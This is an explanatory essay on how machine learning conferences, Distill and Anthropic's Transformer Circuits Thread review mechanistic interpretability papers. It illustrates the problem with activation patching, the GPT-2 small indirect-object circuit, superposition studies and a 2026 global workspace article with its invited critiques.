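# Peer review and conference venues for mechanistic interpretability papers

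## How machine learning papers are reviewed, and what mechanistic interpretability papers claim

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that explains a neural network's behavior in terms of its internal computations. A network learns its behavior from data, so nobody writes down the steps it takes from input to output, and researchers in this field try to recover them. People disagree about who counts as doing this research. Much of the early work appeared in blog posts and preprints (papers that authors put online themselves) that no conference had reviewed.

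Machine learning researchers usually publish their results at annual conferences, whereas researchers in most other sciences publish in journals. The three large general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Their procedures are similar enough that a description of one paper's path can cover all three.

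### The path of one paper

Suppose a small group believes it has worked out how a language model recalls where a building stands. The group submits its paper to a conference's main track, whose accepted papers are published in the proceedings. It uploads the paper to OpenReview, the website all three conferences use for reviewing. The authors leave their names off because review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. If the paper breaks a rule on format or anonymity, the organizers can desk-reject it, which means rejecting it before any reviewer reads it.

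Anonymous review does not always hide who wrote a paper. The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* for 2026 allows authors to post a preprint under their own names. Reviewers must not search for it, but coming across it by accident does not create a conflict of interest, and the reviewer continues with the review. If the work has already circulated as a blog post, a reviewer who follows the field may well know who wrote it.

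Reviewers bid on the papers they would like to read, and the conference then assigns papers to them. Under NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines*, reviewers who feel unqualified for an assigned paper should tell the area chair, who weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. Each reviewer writes an assessment and gives an overall score. At NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML in 2026, scores ran from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). ICLR has changed its scale more than once. According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), its possible scores from 2022 to 2025 were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10.

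Along with the score, each reviewer gives a confidence rating from 1 to 5. A 5 means that the reviewer knows the related work very well and checked the details carefully. A 3 means that the reviewer may have misunderstood some parts, and a 1 means that the assessment is an educated guess. Reviewers rate themselves, but the rating is often the only public evidence of whether an anonymous reviewer knew the subject.

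Authors then reply to the reviews, under rules that differ by conference. At NeurIPS they may write up to 10,000 characters in reply to each review and may mention new results, but they cannot submit a revised paper. The decision is based on the original submission, and any changes to the paper come after acceptance, in the final version. ICML's *2026 Reviewer Instructions* allow three rounds of discussion of 5,000 characters each. ICLR's *2026 Reviewer Guide* lets authors revise the paper during the discussion, so a reviewer's objection can change the paper before it is accepted.

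Finally, the area chair writes a summary judgment and agrees on a recommendation with a senior area chair, who oversees several area chairs. They do not have to follow the reviewers' scores. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes area chairs who successfully argued for papers that reviewers disliked, and others who found serious faults after the author response and got highly rated papers rejected. NeurIPS and ICML publish the reviews of accepted papers, but publish those of rejected papers only if the authors agree. Most statistical studies of reviewing use ICLR's records because they are more complete.

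### What counts as published

The same group could have taken its work elsewhere. The options differ in who checks the work and in what standing it has afterwards.

| Where the work appears | Who checks it | Does it count as published? |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | Several reviewers and an area chair | Yes, in the conference proceedings |
| Workshop (usually a one-day meeting attached to a conference) | Reviewers whom the workshop's own organizers recruit | Usually not: most are non-archival, so authors may submit the paper elsewhere later |
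| Journal | An editor and referees, often over several rounds of revision | Yes |
| Preprint | Nobody, beyond basic screening by the hosting site | No |
| Blog post | The authors and anyone they ask for comments | No |

The NeurIPS 2025 call for workshops describes workshops as an informal setting for work in progress. Both the handbook and the reviewer guidelines allow a non-archival workshop paper to be submitted later to the main track.

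Conferences also differ in how they treat preprints. ICLR does not consider arXiv, the main preprint server, a peer-reviewed venue, and it excuses authors who don't compare their work with papers available only there. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS counted preprints that appeared before March 1 as prior work, just as it did published papers. Because the mechanistic interpretability literature is largely outside conference proceedings, the ICLR rule lets authors skip comparisons with much of what specialists have read.

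### What reviewers look for

The 2026 NeurIPS guidelines ask reviewers to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality. Quality means technical soundness and adequate support for the claims. Clarity means writing and organization that inform the reader, at best well enough for an expert to reproduce the results. Significance concerns whether others are likely to use the ideas or build on them. Originality covers new insights, tasks, framings or methods, and a clear account of how the work differs from earlier work. ICML uses the same four criteria but calls quality "soundness" and clarity "presentation". ICLR instead asks reviewers what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the evidence supports the claims, and what the work adds to knowledge. ICLR does not treat failure to beat the best existing result as grounds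 for rejection by itself.

NeurIPS tells reviewers that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method", and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. ICML uses almost the same words. Under these written criteria, a critique paper, one whose main result tests or disputes an earlier claim, competes equally with the paper it criticizes.

Other rules make it harder for negative results and careful papers of modest impact to score well. For 2026, NeurIPS introduced contribution types, and papers submitted as "Negative Results" face a high bar for both significance and originality because the finding must run counter to a popularly held understanding. Authors can choose the "General" type instead, but the overall scale also favors impact. At both NeurIPS and ICML, a 4 and a 5 both require a technically solid paper, but a 5 also requires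 high impact on some area of AI and a fuller evaluation. ICML instructs reviewers to assess soundness separately from impact, but both go into one overall recommendation, where a careful paper of modest impact has no obvious place above 4.

### Scale and chance

Machine learning conferences now receive enough submissions to strain the supply of expert reviewers. ICLR reports in *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for 19,525 valid submissions. The organizers desk rejected 779 papers, some for citing publications that do not exist, and authors withdrew 5,042. ICLR accepted 5,355 of the 13,763 papers that received a decision and rejected the other 8,408.

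ICLR's stated acceptance rate of 27.4% is a share of all valid submissions, although ICLR describes it as a share of decisions. The 5,355 acceptances were 38.9% of the 13,763 decisions. The difference comes mostly from withdrawals, many of which presumably followed bad reviews. Acceptance rates from different sources therefore can't be compared without knowing their denominators. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) counts only papers that were scored, including withdrawn ones, and reports 28.5% for the same conference.

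That year's review process was also disrupted when someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview during the discussion period and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large subset of the submissions. After reports of threats and attempted collusion, ICLR reset all scores to what they were before the author response and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended.

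Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) ran the largest direct test of how much a paper's outcome depends on which reviewers it gets, reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. As program chairs of NeurIPS 2021, they duplicated a random tenth of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, without telling either committee. The committees disagreed on 203 (23.0%) of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews went out. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%.

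The 23% disagreement rate looks low because both committees rejected most of the papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Some of these were close calls, and counting papers that an area chair had marked as movable up or down as agreements lowers the overall disagreement rate to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. The NeurIPS chairs noted in a blog post that some authors put more work into answering the reviews of the copy with the better scores, a flaw in the design that may have increased disagreement.

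The result agrees with an earlier, smaller trial at the 2014 conference. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired that conference, sent about 170 of its 1,678 submissions to two committees. They describe the trial in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. Lawrence writes on his website that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

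Nobody has published a comparable experiment on the much larger conferences of recent years, but Huang has estimated the disagreement from public data. Huang fitted a statistical model to the scores of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, to separate differences in quality from reviewer noise, and then simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagree on 20 to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over the years. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because when Huang checked the model against the 2021 experiment, it gave 21.9%, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6%. That check left out withdrawn papers and assumed four reviewers per paper. The work is a single-author preprint, and its headline numbers are exploratory.

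Review scores are also hard to compare across topics. Xu and colleagues sorted 50,289 ICLR papers into 219 topics and found that papers with the same average score had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. In 2026, among papers scoring about 5, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics was 6 percentage points. They don't call this bias, since reviewers in different areas may use the scale differently and area chairs may know it. A single acceptance or rejection is therefore weak evidence of a paper's merit. The written reviews, and the changes made in response, are better evidence.

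### A claim about the inside of a network

Reviewers in this field have to judge claims about computations like the one a language model performs when it is given "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers called an activation. The model uses the activation at the last token, "in", to compute a score for every possible next token.

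A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction in activation space. "This building is in Paris" might be one. Researchers do not agree on an exact definition. One attempt to find features automatically uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary. A circuit is a small set of connected model components that researchers think produces one behavior. In this example, the proposed circuit might be a layer that retrieves the city at the token "Tower", followed by an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) that copies the city to "in".

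So far this is only a story that fits the output. Activation patching tests it by intervention:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", for which it predicts "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer replace the activation at the last token of the building's name with the saved one from "Tower". Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
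4. See whether the prediction has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

A common measure is the difference *d* between the model's score for "Paris" and its score for "Rome". The share of the effect that the patch carries over is

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{Colosseum}}}{d_{\text{Eiffel}} - d_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

As a made-up example, if *d* is 4 on the Eiffel prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt and 2 after the patch, the share is 6/8, or 75%. A patch that leaves *d* at −4 gives 0%, and one that raises it to 4 gives 100%.

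A result of 75% is good evidence that the patched activation can steer the answer on this pair of prompts. It does not show that the activation holds the feature "in Paris", because the patch replaced everything that differs between the two activations. It may have carried over the building's identity, which later layers used to look up the city. One could check by patching the same activation into "The Colosseum is made of". If the model now answers "iron", the patch carried over more than the city. A small effect is ambiguous too. If the model has a second route to the answer, patching only the component it normally uses may change little.

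A benchmark result is easier to review than a claim about the inside of a trained network. If a paper reports that a new image classifier labels 91% of a standard test set correctly and the best earlier one managed 89%, both figures are based on the same images and answer key. The reviewer still has to ask whether the comparison was fair and whether two points matter, but it is clear what was measured. For the inside of a network, there is usually no answer key. Reviewers can see that the model answers "Paris", but the claim is about how it got there, and several explanations may fit equally well.

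Much therefore depends on choices the authors made: which prompts to contrast, which components to patch, which measure to report, and how large an effect counts as an explanation. To judge whether the claims are "well supported", a reviewer has to think of the rival explanation and know which control would test for it. The reviewer also has to judge how far the finding generalizes, since a circuit that accounts for fifty landmarks in one small model may not exist in a larger one. The NeurIPS chairs concede in their account of 2025 that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming. When reviewing a benchmark paper, such a reviewer can at least rely on the table of results.

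## Distill and the Transformer Circuits Thread: publishing without a conference

Several founders of mechanistic interpretability published their early work in Distill, an online machine learning journal with its own reviewers. In December 2021, some of them began publishing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website owned by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Chris Olah helped run Distill and writes for the Transformer Circuits Thread.

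### What Distill's reviewers scored

Distill's articles were web pages, often with interactive diagrams. The editors believed that explanations and visualizations suffered because institutions did not see them as real scientific publications, and they hoped that a journal's name would change this. In an editorial update, they counted 12 papers and decided that a low volume was fine as long as the articles were outstanding (Distill, 2018).

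Reviewers using version 0.3 of Distill's worksheet scored each article from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. One was the significance of the contribution. Five covered communication: structure, writing, diagram style, how much the diagrams helped a reader think, and readability given the difficulty of the topic. The other five covered scientific integrity: whether the evidence supported the claims, how critically the authors examined their limitations, how easily someone could replicate or falsify the results, whether the article cited relevant work, and how honest it was overall.

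None of the eleven scores was for novelty. Reviewers did note the type of contribution, but this could be a better explanation of a known result, a new tool or a conceptual advance. NeurIPS makes originality one of its four criteria, though it defines the word broadly. Distill's reviewers also judged significance in light of an article's length, because the editors wanted short pieces with a narrow but valuable scope. Reviewers could accept conjecture if it was clearly labelled. These standards suited a young field in which a useful finding might concern a single family of neurons, but they did not make it easier to judge whether the evidence supported the claims.

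The Circuits thread, which ran in Distill from March 2020 to April 2021, extended the short format by collecting short articles on the inner workings of image classifiers, along with critical comments that the organizers invited from other researchers. Contributors could publish a single finding, such as the pattern of weights between neurons that detect curves, without waiting until they had enough for a full-length paper. Distill had also tried a discussion article, in which several researchers commented on one much debated paper.

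### Why the editors stopped

*Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021) announced on 2 July that the journal would pause for a year, and perhaps indefinitely. Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam, who drafted the announcement, had concluded that the journal's name did little for authors, because institutions open to unusual formats took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and the name did not persuade conservative institutions.

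The editors also had two conflicting jobs. They spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, improving the diagrams, the prose and the presentation of the science, and then had to accept or reject the same work. Sometimes an editor contributed so much that the authors offered co-authorship, which would have been fair but would have ended the editor's independence. The editors also wrote a fair share of Distill's articles, because few people did this kind of work, and critics complained that the journal existed to promote them. For this reason, the editors held back several of their own articles, although they thought readers would value them. Meanwhile, volunteers burned out, and reviewing became about as slow as at an ordinary journal.

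This experience led the editors to argue more generally for self-publication. They doubted that journal review worked well enough to be worthwhile, though they granted that it can catch errors, save readers' time, give junior researchers feedback and make rival groups answer each other's criticism, and that double-blind review may make treatment fairer. They argued that most papers have an audience of a handful of researchers, the same people an editor would ask to review. Reviewers had worked far harder on the discussion articles, where the paper mattered to them and their comments counted as contributions. The editors therefore favored concentrating formal review on important or controversial papers. For other papers, authors could ask colleagues for comments. Authors have every reason to arrange this quickly, and colleagues can concentrate on improving the paper because they are not deciding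 whether it should be published.

But colleagues know the author, and may be reluctant to write that the main result is wrong even when they fully understand the work. An author with no contacts in the field may get no comments at all. The editors said they wanted to support junior researchers and fairness by better means, but they did not propose any. They also had no data on errors under either system. The NeurIPS experiments don't provide that data, because they measured whether two committees agree, and two committees can agree on a paper that is wrong.

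### The Transformer Circuits Thread

Anthropic's researchers write on the Transformer Circuits Thread that they would previously have submitted the work they publish there to Distill. With Distill on hiatus, they followed the example of David Ha, a researcher who had published projects on standalone websites. The Thread began with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and now carries full papers, informal notes and short updates. *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, also appeared there, and later conference papers tested the method.

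The formats differ in how finished the work is meant to be. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. This caveat is sensible, but readers who find the results cited in another paper will not see it.

Since nobody outside the team decides what appears, the amount of checking varies from article to article. *Toy Models of Superposition*, from September 2022, included a good deal of checking. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. The team trained very small networks to compress and reconstruct artificial inputs. Because they had created the features in those inputs, they could compare what each network represented with what it ought to represent, which is unusual in interpretability research.

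Four outside researchers reran many of the article's experiments before release: Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI, Tom McGrath of DeepMind, and Kshitij Sachan, an intern at the nonprofit Redwood Research. They wrote their own code from the description in an early draft. Four more people, including Cammarata and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, sent detailed feedback. Conferences do not expect reviewers to rerun a paper's experiments, so in this respect the article got more checking than most accepted papers.

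The authors also printed ten comments beneath the article, some with replies. Eight came entirely from outsiders. In the most substantial, McGrath solved the smallest case exactly (two features and one dimension to store them in) and found a solution the authors had missed, in which the network gives both features nearly the same weight and cannot distinguish them. The authors replied that they hadn't realized this could happen unless the features were correlated. Sachan reported that the results looked quite different with other activation functions (the rules that turn a neuron's input into its output). Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, of the company Conjecture, had tried to recover features with a sparse autoencoder, which worked on artificial data but gave inconclusive results on a small language model.

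The replications make a bug in the original code an unlikely explanation for the results, but they don't show that large language models store features in this way. The authors based that claim on consistency with what researchers had observed in real networks, and they warned that the findings on geometry and learning were much less certain to carry over. No comment argues that the central idea is mistaken, but the authors invited people with whom they had already discussed preliminary results, so the comments can't establish that no competent researcher disagreed.

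Corrections depend on the authors too. Distill asked readers to report mistakes on GitHub, where the source of its articles was public. After *Toy Models of Superposition* was published, the authors added a list of related work that readers had pointed out and thanked one reader for typo corrections. They also continued to add comments, including one describing a replication that covers both the original article and a follow-up published four months later, in January 2023. This process is quicker and friendlier than a journal's, but no editor can insist on a correction that the authors don't want to make. Some outside tests also appear elsewhere. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which replicates a method that the Thread published in 2025, is on the company's website.

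### Olah and Jermyn's case for qualitative evidence

Many Thread articles rest partly on pictures and examples that the authors ask readers to look at. A reviewer who is used to tables of results might call this anecdotal. Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, argue that such a reviewer may be applying the standards of a more mature science. Adam Jermyn had commented on *Toy Models of Superposition* as an independent researcher and later joined Anthropic. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

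1. Interpretability is a young science without settled concepts. Researchers still debate whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features.
2. A single number leaves out most of what is in a large set of observations. It is safe to rely on one only if researchers already understand what it measures.
3. In a mature field, a number can decide between a few plausible hypotheses. In a young field, the correct hypothesis may not have occurred to anyone.
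4. Researchers should therefore begin with detailed observation, let measurements grow out of it, and treat the early measurements with suspicion.

For the second step they use Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. When plotted, one is a loose cloud around a line and another is a smooth curve. In each of the other two, a single stray point either creates the correlation or distorts it. For the third step they imagine a nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain the Sun's energy. No experiment comparing the theories of the day would have led to the answer, because nobody knew about nuclear reactions.

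Olah and Jermyn think reviewers prefer numbers partly because numbers are defensible. Other scientists will accept that an author who presents data in a familiar format is at least doing science. Olah and Jermyn describe papers that define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it carefully. The error bars may be impeccable even though nobody has checked that the metric tracks the property. In an example from their own team, a new way of training sparse autoencoders produced promising summary statistics. The researchers realized that these were misleading only when they inspected individual features.

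They propose the "signal of structure" in place of statistical significance. This is a pattern in the observations that is too complex to be noise and can't have come from the measuring instrument or any other source, so it must reflect something in the object itself. Their example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope. A lens can distort an image, but it doesn't produce rows of tiny compartments. They make the same claim about the weights between the curve-detecting neurons in the Circuits thread.

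The test also requires ruling out other sources of structure, which is easy to forget. Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an image a network relied on. Some look richly structured, but the structure comes mostly from the original image, so they may reveal little about the network. One control would be to scramble the network's weights and see whether the map changes.

Authors can search through thousands of neurons and publish only the best dozen. Olah and Jermyn argue that very striking observations survive such selection. Hooke's cells would be just as real if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them. This is right for claims that something exists, but not for claims about how common it is or what it does. Ten features that each respond to a clear concept prove that the model has some such features, but these might be 90% of the total or 2%. To find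 out, researchers have to count them in a random sample, and a reviewer can fairly ask for that count, even in a young science.

Authors are badly placed to decide alone that no other source could have produced the pattern, since they chose the measurement and have an interest in the result. Olah and Jermyn themselves write that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. I think this is a reason for more outside criticism than a benchmark paper needs, from people who know the methods well enough to propose a source the authors overlooked.

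### A 2026 article and its invited critics

The Thread's article of 6 July 2026 had critics of this kind. Anthropic announced it in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The article, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word or word piece in a model's vocabulary, the method finds the direction in a layer's activations that, on average over a thousand text samples, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a small set of these directions for flexible reasoning and for reports about its own processing. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered French when asked about the language,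 but still wrote in Spanish when it continued the passage.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares its findings to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. Anthropic invited three commentaries on the paper and published them as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

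Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June 2026. The article was still being revised then, partly in response to their questions. In their first draft, they objected that the theory requires information to enter the workspace in an all-or-nothing way, which the article had not shown. The authors then added an analysis in which early layers represented ambiguous evidence as ambiguous, while later layers quickly settled on one reading. Dehaene and Naccache also thought a capacity of about 25 concepts was too large, because human working memory holds three or four items. A further analysis suggested that the 25 words belong to about six coherent ideas. Reviewers at NeurIPS would have judged the version without these analyses.

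Few conference reviewers could have raised these points. But Dehaene and Naccache have a stake in the answer, and they call the finding a landmark because it gives their own hypothesis a testable form. The second group of commentators, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues who study possible consciousness in AI systems, considered the case for a global workspace inconclusive. In the classic theory the workspace broadcasts to separate modules, and the article offers no evidence that a language model has any. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge in the text that they have not found the theory's full architecture, but the title is unqualified. Unlike an invited commentator, a conference reviewer could have made a more cautious title a condition of a higher score.

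Nanda, who leads a competing interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. He found the evidence for some kind of working memory compelling but did not feel qualified to judge the comparison with the brain. He also looked for rival explanations. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might first work out "France" and then "Paris", or it might combine a vague notion of Frenchness with that of a capital, without any intermediate step. If it skips the intermediate step, swapping out "France" in the middle layers should change the answer about as well as swapping out "Paris". In Claude, swapping "France" worked considerably better, which counts against the rival explanation.

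Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, then repeated part of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They had an advance draft of the article but had to build new test sets.

| Test on Qwen | Result according to Nanda |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept to change what the model reports | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Telling the model to keep a concept in mind | Moderate success |
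| Grouping layers by similarity | Similar bands, but less clean |
| Multilingual prompts and typos | Replicated |
| Association | Low scores, but a success in his view, since the test allowed only one correct answer |
| Facts that take two steps | Weak effect, and swapping the final answer worked better |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated, but the table supports a more guarded reading. His argument against the Frenchness explanation did not carry over to Qwen, where he suspects the facts were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic results, which were among those he found most convincing on Claude, also failed on Qwen. He thinks this may be because his team made a mistake or because Qwen is a weaker model.

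Selected examples are a problem here as well. Gurnee and colleagues write that the lens sometimes produces words they can't make sense of, and that they haven't systematically studied when this happens. Nanda asks for data on false positives. Outsiders can collect such data on open models, and Gurnee and colleagues have made that fairly easy by printing pseudocode, posting results for open models online, and showing that ten text samples work almost as well as a thousand. But Anthropic does not release the weights of Sonnet 4.5. If a result holds on Claude and fails on Qwen, researchers outside the company can't run the experiment needed to determine whether the models differ or the original finding was wrong.

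## Two early papers at ICLR 2023: grokking and indirect object identification

In 2022, researchers close to the Transformer Circuits Thread submitted two papers to ICLR's main track after circulating the work informally. "Interpretability in the Wild" explains how a language model identifies the indirect object of a sentence, such as the person who was given a drink. "Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" explains how a small network learns modular addition. ICLR accepted both for its 2023 conference.

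The conference dates help show which changes reviewers could have caused. According to ICLR's *Dates and Deadlines*, papers were due on 28 September 2022, reviews came out on 5 November, and decisions followed on 21 January 2023. Authors could revise their drafts until 18 November and had until 1 March to upload the final version.

### Choosing "Mary" over "John"

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain one behavior of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word. Mary is the indirect object and John the subject, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). One can solve it in three steps: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out any name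 that occurs twice, and say the one that is left.

The team generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, here the model's raw score (logit) for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

GPT-2 small's performance on the task depends heavily on the measure. The correct name outscored the other one in 99.3% of the sentences, but its average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns some probability to words that are not names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which examines the prompts on which GPT-2 small fails, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. These figures can all be right, and the gap between them became an issue in review.

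### A circuit of 26 heads

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching, their refinement of activation patching. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, but replaced the values along one chosen connection with values from the same sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" shrank, the connection mattered. They looked first for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that influence those, and so on towards the early layers. They found seven classes of heads.

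| Class | What the heads do, according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | Pass information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | Use that information to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
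| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

The evidence is strongest for the three name movers. In one check, Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending perfectly to a name and looked at which tokens its output favored. The name was among the top five in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They ran fewer checks on the duplicate token and induction heads, and they write that they left some out for lack of time.

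"Interpretability in the Wild" identified the backup heads by accident. Disabling all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads had begun to do the copying. The paper added the eight most influential of these to the circuit. This complicates the whole method, since removing a component to see what it does can change what the other components do.

The preprint describes the circuit as 1.1% of the model, counting every pair of an attention head and a token position. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. It leaves out the blocks of ordinary neurons that follow the attention heads in each layer. Wang and colleagues left these blocks running in all their main experiments, and the model could no longer do the task when they disabled every block after the first. Their explanation therefore covers how attention heads route information,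 but not what the neuron blocks contribute.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The three tests depend on knocking out heads. Wang and colleagues knocked out a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences that keep the template's grammar but use three unrelated names, so that no name is repeated. In earlier versions, they averaged over ordinary IOI sentences instead. They explained in a companion post that this average still contained the information that some name had occurred twice, so the heads that detect repetition wrongly seemed to matter little.

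*Faithfulness* asks whether the circuit can do the task as well as the whole model. Write *F(M)* for the average logit difference of the model and *F(C)* for that of the circuit, with every head outside it knocked out. The gap was

$$|F(M)-F(C)| = 0.46$$

which is 13% of the model's 3.56. The circuit therefore recovers 87% of the model's performance on this measure.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose that a model has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. But if the researcher then disables that route in both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails completely while the model carries on with the other route. *Completeness* generalizes this idea. For every set *K* of components in the circuit, the difference

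$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "with *K* knocked out".

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small differences between the circuit and the model. They then searched for the largest difference by building up sets step by step, and found sets with differences of up to 3.09. That is 87% of the model's original score, a figure unrelated to the 87% reported for faithfulness. In the worst cases, the circuit and the model behave almost as differently as they could. Most of the sets that produce these differences mix heads from several classes, in no pattern that the team could interpret.

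*Minimality* means that every part of the circuit is needed. For each component, the team looked for a set of other components to knock out first so that removing the component afterwards clearly changed the score. Every component passed, but some changed the score by as little as 1% of the original logit difference, so the test rules out little more than components that do nothing.

Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads and with fewer heads that detect repetition. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. But it did much worse on completeness with random subsets and whole classes of heads. This is the main argument for the full circuit, which better accounts for the model's redundancy. Under the worst-case search, which was the hardest test, both circuits did about equally badly.

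The team then used the circuit to predict when the model would make errors. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause mistakes. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With a control sentence about John, the share was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the rise. The team concedes that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

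### Where the 28 heads went

The reported size of the circuit differs between versions of the abstract. Wang and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS 2022 workshop on machine learning safety. In the workshop abstract, they reported 28 heads and described the task as one that "requires logical reasoning". In the preprint, they reported 26 heads and described IOI simply as a natural language task. They also wrote that their approach relies on causal interventions, whereas the workshop abstract had listed "causal interventions and projections".

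ICLR's reviewers did not prompt these corrections, because the 26-head preprint appeared in the first days of November 2022, before ICLR released its reviews. The authors may have found the error themselves or heard about it from colleagues or the workshop's reviewers, but no one has said publicly which.

ICLR's website listing for *Interpretability in the Wild* still gives 28 heads and includes the phrase about logical reasoning, probably because the site took the abstract from the original submission form. Anyone who compared the listing with the preprint and assumed that the conference version came last would wrongly conclude that the paper gained two heads and a bolder claim during review. Every version of the abstract includes the admission that the tests "point to remaining gaps in our understanding", so reviewers did not have to ask for it.

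### What a critical reviewer caught

The best account of the review comes from Lawrence Chan, who helped write the replies to the reviewers and was a co-author of the grokking paper. By his recollection, the indirect object identification paper originally defined the task as completing sentences like the one about the store with the word "Mary". A reader would take this to mean that the model outputs "Mary", but the experiments measured only whether "Mary" scores higher than "John". Chan writes that the authors made this clear only near the end of the review process, thanks to one of the critical reviewers.

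The preprint, which came out before the reviews, fits his account. Its introduction still says that IOI sentences should be completed with "Mary". The authors give the figures of 99.3% and 49% on the following pages, so they weren't hiding anything, but they claimed more in their definition than their main measure could support.

According to the preprint's acknowledgments, eleven people had given feedback on it, including Chan, Nanda and several other specialists. The preprint still contained the loose definition, though someone may have raised the problem and been ignored. Either way, the episode counts against the Distill editors' view that comments from colleagues can provide most of what formal review does. The anonymous reviewer had less contact with the project than these readers, which may be why the reviewer noticed the problem.

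Chan says that the review process also considerably toned down several strong claims, though he doesn't list them. According to a comment posted in the name of ICLR's program chairs, the reviewers' main concerns were a thin discussion of limitations and a few overstated or poorly supported claims. The comment called for a more critical discussion and substantial changes to the writing. The preprint discusses limitations only briefly, mentioning the components that the team did not understand and the small size of GPT-2 small compared with the best models of the time.

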